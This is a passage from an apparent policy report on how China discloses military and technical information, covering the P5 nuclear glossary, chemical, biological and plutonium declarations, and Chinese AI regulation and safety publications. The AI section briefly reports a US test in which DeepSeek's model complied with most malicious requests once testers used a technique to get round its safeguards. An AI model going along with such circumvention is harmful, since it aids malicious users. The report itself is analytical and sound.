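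The P5 process later stalled. China hosted a conference in January 2019 to revive it, where the five decided to continue the glossary. Their experts met three more times in Beijing that year and once in London in February 2020, then finished the text in 2021. China submitted the second edition on 31 December 2021 as a working paper of the P5 (2021).

In the 2015 foreword, the five states credited China's "leadership", but the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) says that China coordinated the joint efforts in those same years. The Chinese text changed in the same way. Tact may explain the change, or one of the other four states may have insisted on it.

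There is no sign of a third edition. In 2022 the five promised only to keep discussing the glossary's topics. China chaired the P5 process from August 2024 to August 2025 and convened an expert meeting in Dubai on nuclear doctrines. Britain then took over and held two meetings by December 2025, on doctrines and risk reduction. Neither government mentioned new work on terms in its account of these meetings. British Pugwash (2026), a nuclear disarmament group, records that the 2026 NPT review conference ended without consensus.

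### What the two editions contain

The 2015 edition has 227 terms. The 2022 edition adds 60 new ones and does not reprint the old ones, so a reader needs both. The index numbers show how the terms divide by subject:

| Subject | 2015 | Added in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control and strategic policy | 4 | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons and missiles | 11 | 6 |
| Nuclear tests and their detection | 25 | 4 |
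| Production of nuclear material | 28 | 7 |
| Non-proliferation and safeguards | 55 | 6 |
| Nuclear energy | 27 | 10 |
| Safety and security | 15 | 10 |
| Verification, monitoring and inspection | Within safeguards | 12 |
| Appendices (treaties, organisations, basic science and other terms) | 62 | 2 |
| Total | 227 | 60 |

The glossary's largest chapter covers safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirms that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA had already defined many of the terms in that chapter. Many other entries come from physics or engineering, such as "isotope", "boiling water reactor" and "yellowcake". The five governments had little to argue about in these entries.

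The most substantial addition in 2022 was the chapter on verification. The 2015 edition covered inspections mainly as part of IAEA safeguards, whereas the new chapter covers checks on arms control agreements. One entry is "information barrier", equipment or procedures that let an inspector take the necessary measurement without learning secrets. Another is "perimeter-portal continuous monitoring", in which inspectors or their instruments watch a site's fence and gates around the clock. The 2015 edition also has terms from American and Russian arms treaties, such as "self-contained dispensing mechanism", the part of a missile that aims and releases its warheads.

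China thus has agreed Chinese equivalents for much of the vocabulary it would need in a nuclear arms negotiation, but it declines to join one with the United States and Russia. In its 2026 report to the NPT conference, it said that demanding it join was not fair, reasonable or realistic at this stage.

### What the five left out

Just four of the 287 terms appear under the heading "strategic policy". In 2015 the only entry was "nuclear parity", a rough equality between two countries' nuclear forces. The 2022 edition added "de-target", "nuclear declaratory policy" and "positive security assurances". The scientists had listed 50 terms under "nuclear strategy".

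| Term | Scientists, 2008 | P5, either edition |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Listed | Absent |
| Minimum deterrence | Listed | Absent |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | Listed | Absent |
| Strategic stability | Listed | Absent |

The inclusion of these terms in the scientists' index shows that Chinese and American specialists considered them important. The specialists did not necessarily agree on definitions, since many of the entries are simple translations.

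The oddest omission from the glossary is "strategic stability", a phrase the five governments used in at least five joint statements between 2009 and 2016. Defining it would probably have forced them to take sides on missile defence, because China argues that a global missile defence system undermines strategic stability and the United States is building one. All five could continue to endorse the phrase if it stayed undefined.

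A similar explanation fits the treatment of security assurances. The 2022 edition includes the term "positive assurance", a promise to help a country without nuclear weapons if someone attacks or threatens it with them. All five have given one. Neither edition defines "negative assurance", a promise not to use nuclear weapons against such a country. China gives this promise unconditionally, while the others attach exceptions.

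These omissions are not good evidence of Chinese evasion. The working group decided by consensus, so any of the five states could block an entry, and it published no record of which states did so. China is the only one of the five with an unconditional no-first-use policy, so it had an obvious interest in including the term "no first use", while the other four had more reason to keep it out.

Where the five did define a sensitive term, they often chose wording that suited all of them. They defined nuclear disarmament as the process leading to the "ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons", along with any measure that contributes to it. A state that retired one old warhead could therefore claim to be disarming, even if it was building ten new ones. They defined nuclear declaratory policy as "policy related to nuclear forces that is promulgated through public statements and documents".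 This is accurate but does not help a reader judge whether a government means what it declares.

In 2000, and again in 2022, the five promised not to aim their nuclear weapons at any country. But they defined de-targeting as keeping missile systems "not targeted on the national territory of any state in peacetime", which can narrow the promise by leaving out wartime.

### What agreement on "transparency" commits a state to

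In 2015 the P5 Working Group defined transparency as a state's "voluntary disclosure of information relating to its national security policies". The five states added that transparency is based on "undiminished security for all" and normally serves to improve understanding and give assurances about a state's intentions and capabilities.

Suppose three nuclear powers accept this definition. The first publishes a long account of when it would use nuclear weapons but gives no figures, the second publishes the number of its warheads, and the third publishes nothing. The first two have both practised transparency, although a neighbour trying to judge the size of a threat would learn much more from the number of warheads. The third has not been transparent, but it has not broken a promise either, because the definition describes disclosure without requiring it.

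The five also specified that the glossary has no legal status, does not change the meaning of any term in a treaty or national law, and does not bind anyone politically in later negotiations. China therefore cannot use the word "voluntary" to escape a treaty that requires it to declare its warheads. The United States accepted the definition without conceding that nuclear disclosure should always be voluntary.

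The agreement does tell negotiators what the other side means. An American official who asks China for "transparency" and wants a warhead count now knows that a statement of policy would satisfy the agreed definition. The official has to ask for the count. (An agreed definition of an AI incident would likewise leave open whether anyone had to report one.)

The 2022 edition moved slightly towards firmer obligations. The P5 Working Group defined a "transparency measure" as a voluntary or agreed rule or measure for providing information on plans, activities or capabilities, and "information exchange" as the "agreed, reciprocal disclosure of information" between states. So China has accepted terms for compulsory and mutual disclosure, but it has not agreed to such disclosure.

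### The case for the glossary

Misunderstandings over words are a problem in arms control. Two scientific groups with long experience of each other kept running into them, so officials who meet less often probably do too. The 2022 edition of the glossary offers some evidence of this. Where the English text has "agreement or arrangement", the French translators usually added that an arrangement is not legally binding. A French reader might otherwise have missed the distinction.

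The five left some mismatches between languages. In English, nuclear declaratory policy concerns nuclear forces, while in Russian it concerns the use of nuclear forces, so a statement about how many warheads a country plans to build would fit the English definition better. The 2015 entry on spontaneous fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus without an outside trigger, has a plainer error. The English text describes the process as otherwise the same as fission caused by a neutron, but the Russian describes it as completely different. Neither error is likely to cause a crisis, but both weaken the claim that the five agreed on exact meanings in four languages.

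It is unknown whether the glossary has prevented any misunderstanding. China's foreign ministry credits it with building trust and preventing miscalculation but gives no examples. Such successes would be hard to observe, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence against the claim.

The habit of working together is easier to document. The experts met seven times between 2012 and 2020, including six times in Beijing. They continued meeting in September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, and finished the glossary's second edition during the pandemic. The five governments produced little else together in those years. At their 2016 conference they listed three main achievements: the glossary, the common format for reports and a group of experts on monitoring nuclear tests.

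The project also gave China a leading role. China has often taken part in transparency mechanisms while resisting requests for more detail, but here it organised the meetings, produced the book and kept the work going for almost a decade. The subject suited China because its weapons scientists had already compiled a similar list and nobody had to reveal anything. China's persistence is therefore good evidence that it will invest in technical cooperation, but weak evidence that it will disclose facts about its forces.

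### Words instead of numbers?

Critics can object that the P5 worked for years on a dictionary when other countries wanted to know how many weapons they had. Japan had made a specific request in 2008, a year before the first P5 conference. As BASIC (2026), a British research organisation, recounts, Japan proposed that the nuclear-weapon states report on their warheads, missiles, fissile material and plans. (Fissile material is the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from which states make nuclear weapons.)

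The P5 responded with the format that France had coordinated. The five agreed on common headings for their national reports but left the contents to each government. China used these headings in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which it published in April 2026. Japan's list is a useful test of that report:

| Japan's proposal | China's 2026 report |
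|---|---|
| Reductions in warheads and delivery systems | No totals and no reductions; the names of five missile types that China showed at a parade in September 2025 |
| Reductions in supporting infrastructure | The closure of weapons sites in Chongqing, Qinghai and elsewhere |
| Progress on dismantling weapons | Nothing |
| Fissile material: production, surplus and disposal | Support for negotiating a ban on production; no stocks and no date when China stopped |
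| Changes in doctrine | A long account of policy, with little on what has changed |
| Plans for disarmament | China will join talks "when conditions are ripe", after the largest nuclear powers make deep cuts |

The ministry is most informative on doctrine. It states that China will not use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. Chinese nuclear forces normally stay at a "moderate" level of alert, which the Central Military Commission would raise if China came under nuclear threat. The commission would order a counterstrike only after a nuclear attack on China. This is useful to a foreign planner, although much of it describes intentions, as in the white papers.

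The ministry also states that China keeps its nuclear force at the minimum its security requires, but it gives no number, so readers cannot tell whether that minimum has changed. It does give specific figures for civilian matters, such as 30 nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, 59 power reactors in operation, and 1.73 million tonnes of food and farm products treated with radiation each year.

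China defends the omissions partly by repeating the argument in its white papers that each state should decide how much to disclose. It adds that sensitive details could help other countries or groups acquire nuclear weapons, and that "inappropriate" openness could upset strategic stability. These are reasonable objections to publishing warhead designs or missile locations, but much weaker objections to publishing the total size of the arsenal. That number would not help anyone build a bomb or find a launcher, though it might show a rival that the force was small enough to destroy.

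The ministry also calls the no-first-use promise "the most practical measure of transparency". The promise fits the P5's 2015 definition of transparency, because a state that announces its policy discloses information about it. But the promise does not show how many nuclear weapons China has.

### How the other four compare

Britain reports in the same format. The UK Government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* covers 2022 to 2026. Britain circulated an early version, *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21*, in March 2025, giving other countries more than a year to study it before the conference. Reaching Critical Will's *National reports submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* also lists a French report.

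The common format makes the reports easier to compare but does not produce equal disclosure. The following figures include what each government has published elsewhere:

| State | Warheads | Military fissile material |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 in its stockpile in September 2023 | Totals published for plutonium in 2009 and uranium in 2013 |
| United Kingdom | A ceiling of 260 | 3.2 tonnes of plutonium and about 22 tonnes of highly enriched uranium |
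| France | 300, stated in 2015 | No total |
| Russia | No total | No total |
| China | No total | No total |

The British figures come from NTI, which notes that Britain raised its ceiling from an earlier commitment of 180. A ceiling is less informative than a count, since Britain could have any number of warheads below it. The French figure is more than a decade old. Even so, both governments have given outsiders an idea of how large their arsenals are.

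Russia, like China, withholds its total. But for years it exchanged figures on its long-range nuclear forces with the United States under the New START treaty and let American inspectors check them. It suspended its participation in 2023. China has never accepted a similar arrangement for its nuclear weapons. Of the five, China has therefore disclosed the least about its numbers, leaving aside separate declarations of civil plutonium, although it has the most categorical public policy on when it would use its weapons.

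None of this shows that the glossary took the place of numbers. China withheld its warhead total long before the working group existed, and the five states negotiated their reporting format at the same time as the glossary. They could have added a heading for warhead totals to that format if they had wanted to, and a few meetings about definitions are unlikely to have prevented them.

The critics have a stronger case about how the five presented the glossary. The five states submitted both editions to the NPT conferences as an important step towards a 2010 commitment to "further enhance transparency and increase mutual confidence". China's ministry also lists its work on the glossary in the transparency chapter of its 2026 report. The glossary may well have increased confidence, but the P5 themselves define transparency as disclosing information about a state's security policies, and a list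 of agreed terms does not disclose any.

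## How China behaves under other declaration duties

The UN Register and the UN spending report are voluntary, so they reveal little about how China treats an obligation. For comparison, a treaty requires China to declare its chemical plants and admit inspectors, a political commitment calls for a yearly return on biological research, and voluntary guidelines call for figures on civil plutonium. China files regularly on chemistry and biology but has reported nothing on plutonium since 2017.

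### Chemical weapons: a treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers many chemicals that also have civilian uses. Manufacturers use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics, for example. Members therefore have to declare certain industrial plants as well as any past or present chemical weapons. They send these declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. Each member "shall make annual declarations" (OPCW, 2026), and those on the past year's activities are due within 90 days of the year's end. Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites to check them against the declarations.

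China prepared early for its declaration duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, issuing regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before it ratified the treaty. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a national office in the industry ministry now coordinates the work, with provincial agencies below it. China has also declared a small past chemical weapons programme. NTI dates the declaration to 1997, while the US government apparently dates it to 1998.

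The State Council Information Office counts 701 OPCW inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and says no other member has declared as many industrial sites or received as many inspections. China has the world's largest chemical industry, which probably explains much of its high count. Still, foreign officials have inspected Chinese industrial sites about 18 times a year on average, and China allows nothing similar for its nuclear weapons.

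China (2025) told the OPCW's Executive Council that it "has always submitted high-quality declarations on time". China's similar claim about its military spending reports is false, but this one is easier to believe because the OPCW receives the declarations and knows when they arrived. In 2023 China submitted a paper calling for a "more reasonable and more efficient" inspection system. As the most inspected member, it would gain from a lighter one.

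The main dispute is with the United States. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) does not certify that China has met its obligations, and American reports have withheld that certification since 2021. The department says scientists at a Chinese military institute have shown interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl, and that other Chinese organisations do military research on venoms and marine toxins. This finding is milder than the one on Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria, which the department certifies as non-compliant.

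The American complaint about China concerns research that might breach the ban on weapons. The department also lists things that Iran, Myanmar and Russia failed to declare, but its finding on China lists none. This is only modest evidence in China's favour, because the report mostly leaves out older complaints. The inspections cannot settle the matter, because routine visits go to declared sites and the disputed research may be taking place elsewhere.

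China replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement, which does not answer a question about military research. It also opposed a 2021 decision by the treaty's members that spraying drugs of this kind is inconsistent with law enforcement. In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria, it argued that the treaty lets each state choose its policing methods, provided the types and quantities of chemicals fit the purpose.

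### The weapons Japan left in China

Japanese forces abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says searchers have found them in more than 120 locations. Under the treaty, Japan must pay for their destruction and supply the experts and equipment. The original deadline was 2007, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, and the State Council Information Office says Japan has missed four deadlines.

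China must declare the weapons it finds, including their location, type and number. These declarations are weak evidence of openness, because they embarrass Japan and help China get the weapons removed.

China's complaints about Japan are more revealing. China says that Japan has never given "comprehensive, detailed and accurate information" about where its abandoned chemical weapons are. Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025) reports that when Japan submitted a progress report in November 2025, the head of the Chinese delegation, Wang Daxue, objected that it dealt only with destruction and investment and avoided the fundamental problems. China was objecting that Japan's report was incomplete, which is what other governments say about China's military reports. China (2026) has since asked for stronger OPCW monitoring and verification of Japan's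 work. China therefore accepts, at least in Japan's case, that a voluntary account by the responsible government may not be enough.

### Biological weapons: returns that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention, which China joined in 1984, has no inspectors. Its members instead exchange yearly returns, as Shearer, Potter and colleagues explain in *BWC confidence-building measures*. The returns are due by 15 April, and the current form has six parts:

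- Research centres and laboratories, and national programmes of biological defence
- Outbreaks of disease
- Publication of research
- Laws and regulations
- Past offensive or defensive programmes
- Vaccine factories

A government can also tick a box to say that it has nothing to declare, or nothing new.

The American government calls the returns politically binding, meaning that a state that skips one breaks a promise but not the law. Other governments disagree about whether the returns are voluntary. At talks in August 2025, delegates repeated their old positions, and several proposed making the returns mandatory to settle the question, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), a report by a specialist who follows the convention's meetings.

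China filed a return under the BWC's confidence-building measures every year from 1989 to 2024, including the years when it was boycotting the Register. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) lists the returns through 2021, and the U.S. State Department (2025) confirms that they continued through 2024. By 2021, Britain, Russia and the United States had missed none since the returns began in 1987, and France had missed four. Most governments filed much less regularly. Only 19 filed in 1989, and 113 of 189 members filed in 2024, the record year, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025).

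It is unclear whether China lets the public read its returns. Each government can publish its returns or restrict them to other members, and only 35 to 40 per cent of those filed between 2017 and 2021 were public. Language is a further obstacle, because China almost certainly files in Chinese and the convention has no budget for translation. About 1 per cent of the returns from those years, or four or five, were in Chinese, and China filed five.

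The support unit has no mandate to analyse the contents of the returns, so the official statistics show which states filed but not what they left out. The U.S. State Department assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production sites in Beijing and Lingbao. It says that no Chinese return has ever mentioned the programme or identified the sites, and that the returns also leave out research on marine toxins at Chinese institutions.

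If the Americans are right, the past programme is the more serious omission, because the form explicitly covers such programmes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) gives the charge a little support, since its list of the main contents of China's returns touches on every part of the form except past programmes. It is less clear whether China had to report the toxin research, since that depends partly on whether the work counts as biological defence.

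These are the judgements of a rival government, which has not published most of its evidence. The department also says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated the old programme. It is harsher on Russia, which it says maintains an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. Russia has filed every year since 1987, usually reporting "nothing new to declare" about its biological defence research. A state can therefore file every year and still face very serious accusations, and filing takes little effort.

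China says it has always met its obligations under the convention. It and Russia accuse the United States of withholding meaningful information about its military biological work, and want the returns to cover such work in other countries. China has been less willing to discuss its own compliance. Its officials did not appear at a planned video meeting on the subject with American officials, blaming technical problems. The Washington Times (2021) called this the first such refusal in four years.

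China calls for stronger verification than the Biological Weapons Convention now provides. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs advocates a legally binding protocol "with an effective verification mechanism". On nuclear weapons, by contrast, China wants transparency to stay voluntary. China may expect a biological protocol to expose more about the United States than about itself, or it may doubt that governments will ever agree on one. But it accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so there is no reason to assume it is bluffing.

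### Civil plutonium: the returns that stopped

Power reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or, in principle, in bombs. In 1997 China and eight other states adopted voluntary guidelines, known as INFCIRC/549, under which they send the IAEA yearly figures for their civil plutonium stocks. The agency circulates the figures to its members.

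China's last return is a letter dated 18 September 2017, which gives its plutonium stock at the end of 2016 and is reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). The first missing return is the one for the end of 2017, which other states sent in 2018, although some accounts say that China stopped reporting in 2017. By 2 March 2026 China had submitted none of the eight returns for 2017 to 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery* notes that other participants are sometimes late, but by no more than about a year.

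China declared very little plutonium. Its first declared stock of separated civil plutonium was 13.8 kg at the end of 2010, and this had grown to 40.9 kg by the end of 2016. For 2024, Russia reported 66.1 tonnes, more than 1,600 times China's 2016 figure, and Britain reported 140.9 tonnes, including plutonium it stores for other countries.

China does not appear to have explained why it stopped publishing a figure for civilian material that it had published for years. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues* (2025) says that transparency and reporting "cannot replace nuclear disarmament". Neither that argument nor China's preference for voluntary nuclear transparency explains why it now withholds the figure.

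Outside analysts mostly suspect a military reason. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation calls plutonium the bottleneck in Chinese warhead production and notes that China had begun strengthening its plutonium programme shortly before the reports stopped. China is also building breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume. Al Jazeera reported that nobody outside the Chinese agencies and companies involved knew whether the reactors also had a military purpose.

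The civil figure could become sensitive if China's civil plutonium stock grows to rival its military one. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* estimates that China has about 2.9 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and stopped producing it by about 1989. The 40.9 kg in the last return was 1.4 per cent of that, so foreign planners could learn almost nothing from it about how many warheads China could build. But if new civilian plants separated half a tonne a year, their output would match the military stock within six years. A yearly return would then help rivals estimate the largest arsenal China could have.

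This does not show that China is diverting civil plutonium to weapons. China might only want to keep that option open, or to leave its rivals uncertain for the defensive reasons Rust gives for its nuclear secrecy in general.

Neglect is a possible and innocent explanation for China's missing plutonium returns, but an unlikely one. China has lapsed in reporting its military spending too, so it may have become careless about voluntary reports in general. However, it resumed the spending reports after missing two years, whereas it has missed eight plutonium returns in a row. The plutonium return is also much shorter than the biological one, which China has never stopped sending.

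### What explains the difference?

| | Chemical | Biological | Civil plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Treaty obligation | Political commitment | Voluntary guidelines |
| Verification | Inspection of declared sites | None | None under the guidelines |
| Do other states file? | Nearly all must | 113 of 189 in 2024 | Britain and Russia still do |
| Military sensitivity | Mostly low, except for weapons and defence programmes | High for military research and past programmes | Low until about 2016, then probably rising |
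| Does China file? | Yes, on time by its own account | Every year since 1989 | Not since 2017 |
| Main doubt | Military research on drugs and toxins | A past programme and toxin research missing from the returns | Eight missing returns |

Legal force alone does not explain which declarations China files. China files those that treaties require, but it has also sent a biological return every year since 1989, although these returns are not legally binding. It has stopped reporting under the plutonium guidelines, a fairly similar political commitment, even though its 2017 letter said that it was reporting "in accordance with China's commitment".

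Verification does not explain the contrast between China's plutonium and biological declarations, because nobody checks either one. Reciprocity does not explain it well either. France and the United States declared their plutonium stocks for 2017, the first year China missed, so China was not copying them when it stopped. China also began filing biological returns when very few other countries did.

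Military sensitivity is the explanation that best fits China's reporting record. China stopped reporting on plutonium as its nuclear programme changed, while the guidelines stayed the same and other states kept reporting. The alleged gaps in its biological returns also concern sensitive subjects: a weapons programme and toxin research with possible military uses. By contrast, most of what China declares about chemicals concerns civilian industry.

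The exception is China's past chemical weapons programme, which it declared even though the subject was military. It has never declared the biological programme that the United States says it had. A treaty required the chemical declaration and provided for inspections, but no such requirement or inspections applied to the biological programme. This suggests that China will report harmless facts on almost any terms, but will report sensitive ones only under a binding duty backed by inspection.

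The difference may have another explanation. According to the American account, the biological programme continued for several years after China joined the biological convention in 1984. If that is true, a full declaration would amount to confessing a violation. Declaring the chemical programme carried no such risk, because China described it as already ended when it joined the chemical convention. If the American account is wrong, China may have had nothing to declare under the biological convention.

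Three cases are too few to separate four factors, especially because the chemical treaty has both legal force and inspection, while the other two arrangements have neither. China's good record under the treaty might be due to the law, the inspectors or both. China also has a special reason to uphold the treaty, which obliges Japan to clean up the chemical weapons it abandoned in China.

China also chose which duties to accept. Governments tend to avoid treaties that would expose what they most want to hide, and China has declined to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia. It may therefore comply better with the treaties it joined than it would with one it accepted reluctantly. China could accept an AI reporting duty willingly or reluctantly. Sensitivity is also hard to measure. Outsiders judge it partly by what China withholds, so using it to explain the withholding is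 somewhat circular. This is less of a problem in the plutonium case because outsiders can see the new reactors for themselves.

A binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would be a better test, because it would add legal force and inspection without changing the subject. If China then declared a past programme that it had left out of its yearly returns, the new rules would be the likely reason. Talks that might lead to one have moved slowly. The ninth session ended in August 2026 with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and the last session begins on 7 December 2026.

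## What China already discloses about AI

No treaty yet obliges governments to report facts about AI to each other, so there are no Chinese treaty reports on AI to check. Chinese companies, however, have had to report to their own regulators since 2022, and some publish safety results. In international talks, China has endorsed many principles on AI, but it does not appear to have accepted any duty to report facts about its own systems.

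### What companies file with Chinese regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs two filing systems. The older one covers recommendation algorithms, such as the software that picks the next video in an app. Its rules took effect on 1 March 2022, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The newer one covers generative AI under interim measures from 2023. These measures apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots open to the public.

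A chatbot has to go through both systems, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing". The company files the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the provincial office. A company that only connects its product to a model someone else has filed has the lighter duty of registering with a local office.

The algorithm rules give a company ten working days from launch to state its name, the type of algorithm and the field of use, and to submit an assessment of the algorithm's safety. The generative AI filing requires more work. A technical document that China's cyber security standards committee issued in February 2024 tells companies how to test a model before they file:

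1. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks.
2. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.
3. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer.
4. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of questions it should answer, so a company cannot pass by building a model that refuses everything.

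The company also has to check samples of its training data. Most of the 31 risks concern what a model might write, such as calls to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. The regulator learns much less from the results about whether a model could help someone break into a power grid or build a biological weapon. China's voluntary AI safety framework of September 2025 discusses such dangers, including loss of human control, but it is not a filing requirement.

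Very little of this reaches the public:

| What the company gives the regulator | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Its identity and the name of the service | Both, with a filing number and date |
| How the algorithm works and what it is for | A short description, for algorithms only |
| The assessment of the algorithm's safety | Nothing |
| The sources of its training data and the results of the checks | Nothing |
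| Test questions and pass rates | Nothing |

The regulator can also ask a company to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works. The 2023 measures require officials to keep confidential any trade or state secrets they learn.

The public lists name well-known systems. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) mentions DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. Services already in use must prominently display their model name and filing number, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. Anyone in China can therefore check whether a chatbot has been through the filing process.

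The lists have grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Subtracting that year's additions gives the figures for the end of 2024. The latest figures come from *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a web page by AppInChina, which sells help with filing.

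The 988 filings can include the same model more than once. AppInChina explains that companies must file models they have fine-tuned or deployed independently as well as those they developed. If ten companies each ran their own copy of one DeepSeek model for the public, the list would grow by ten. The measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public. A laboratory could train its most powerful model for internal research, or supply one to the PLA, without having to file it under these rules. The lists also omit computing power.

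Companies must also report incidents. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that finds illegal content has to stop it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. Since November 2025, a wider rule on cyber security incidents has given most network operators four hours to report a serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. A leak of more than a million people's personal data counts as serious. An AI system that ignored its operators would probably count only if it caused a kind of damage the rule lists. Under both rules, the reports go to the authorities, not the public.

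The system is still expanding. In April 2026, five agencies jointly published rules for AI companions and other human-like services, and the rules took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

China therefore could not plausibly claim to be unable to provide similar information about public AI services if other governments asked for it, because its officials already collect it, company by company. But the rules are evidence of control more than of openness. They let the state supervise what citizens read and write, and a government may collect a great deal of information for that purpose without wanting foreigners to see any of it.

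The United States has moved in almost the opposite direction. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above a very high threshold of computing power and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That September, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. China's regulator can demand more from companies than the US federal government can under any comparable AI rule, but California's law does more to inform the public.

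### What Chinese developers publish

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 explaining what level of risk from their models they considered intolerable and how they would stay below it. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. By December 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind, none of them Chinese.

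In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by a national industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about their safety work. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, but an outsider would have trouble telling when a company had broken its promises.

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the closest Chinese equivalent of a Western safety framework. It sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which a model should never cross. The laboratory also published results for Chinese and foreign models on risks such as cyber attacks, biological misuse and deception. It found that some models had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. Little in China's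 military returns and white papers is as specific.

DeepSeek has published some test results too. It included a safety evaluation in the supplementary material to its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. DeepSeek compared R1 with foreign models and reported that R1's safety was moderate without the extra filters it uses in its own service. That result was unflattering, since anyone can download the model and run it without the filters.

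The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades Chinese and American developers. The institute gathers evidence on matters such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and independent experts grade each company. In July 2025, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI got an F, the lowest grade among seven companies, while Anthropic got the highest, a C+. In the next edition, that December, the three Chinese companies covered got grades in the D range, as did two American companies, xAI and Meta.

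The institute itself cautioned against reading the Chinese grades too literally, because the index rewards self-regulation and voluntary publication. These are less common in Chinese business, and Chinese companies have less need to regulate themselves because the state already does it. A company might send the CAC extensive test results and still score badly. This is a fair objection to using the grades to judge how safe the models are, but it has less force when they are used to judge what outsiders can learn, because outsiders cannot see results that only the regulator holds.

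Many leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so foreigners can test the models without the developers' permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models this way in September 2025. It reported that when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but other researchers can repeat the test.

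Nothing in China's military record resembles its AI developers' release of model weights that anyone, including rivals, can download and examine. But the weights do not reveal the training data or what a company has built and not released, and a developer can stop publishing them at any time. Publishing them is also a commercial decision by companies, so it reveals little about how the government would treat a request for facts about systems it considered sensitive.

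### Military AI: principles and votes

China accepted some principles on military AI early. In February 2023, at the first international summit on the responsible use of military AI, in The Hague, both China and the United States endorsed a short call to action. The United States then drew up its own Political Declaration, which more than 50 states have joined, but China has not. The declaration asks participants to review weapons for legality, train their personnel, make it possible to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, and release "appropriate information" about how they are doing this. The request for information is the closest any of these texts comes to a reporting commitment, although each government decides what is appropriate.

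The United States endorsed the final document at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Neither country endorsed the final document at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the third summit, relayed in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, explained China's idea of "human-centered" military AI and urged all countries to be prudent.

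The UN has meanwhile taken up the subject. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe how in 2025 the Secretary-General issued a first report on military AI and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges about it. The Assembly's votes that December, which the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists, put the United States and China on different sides:

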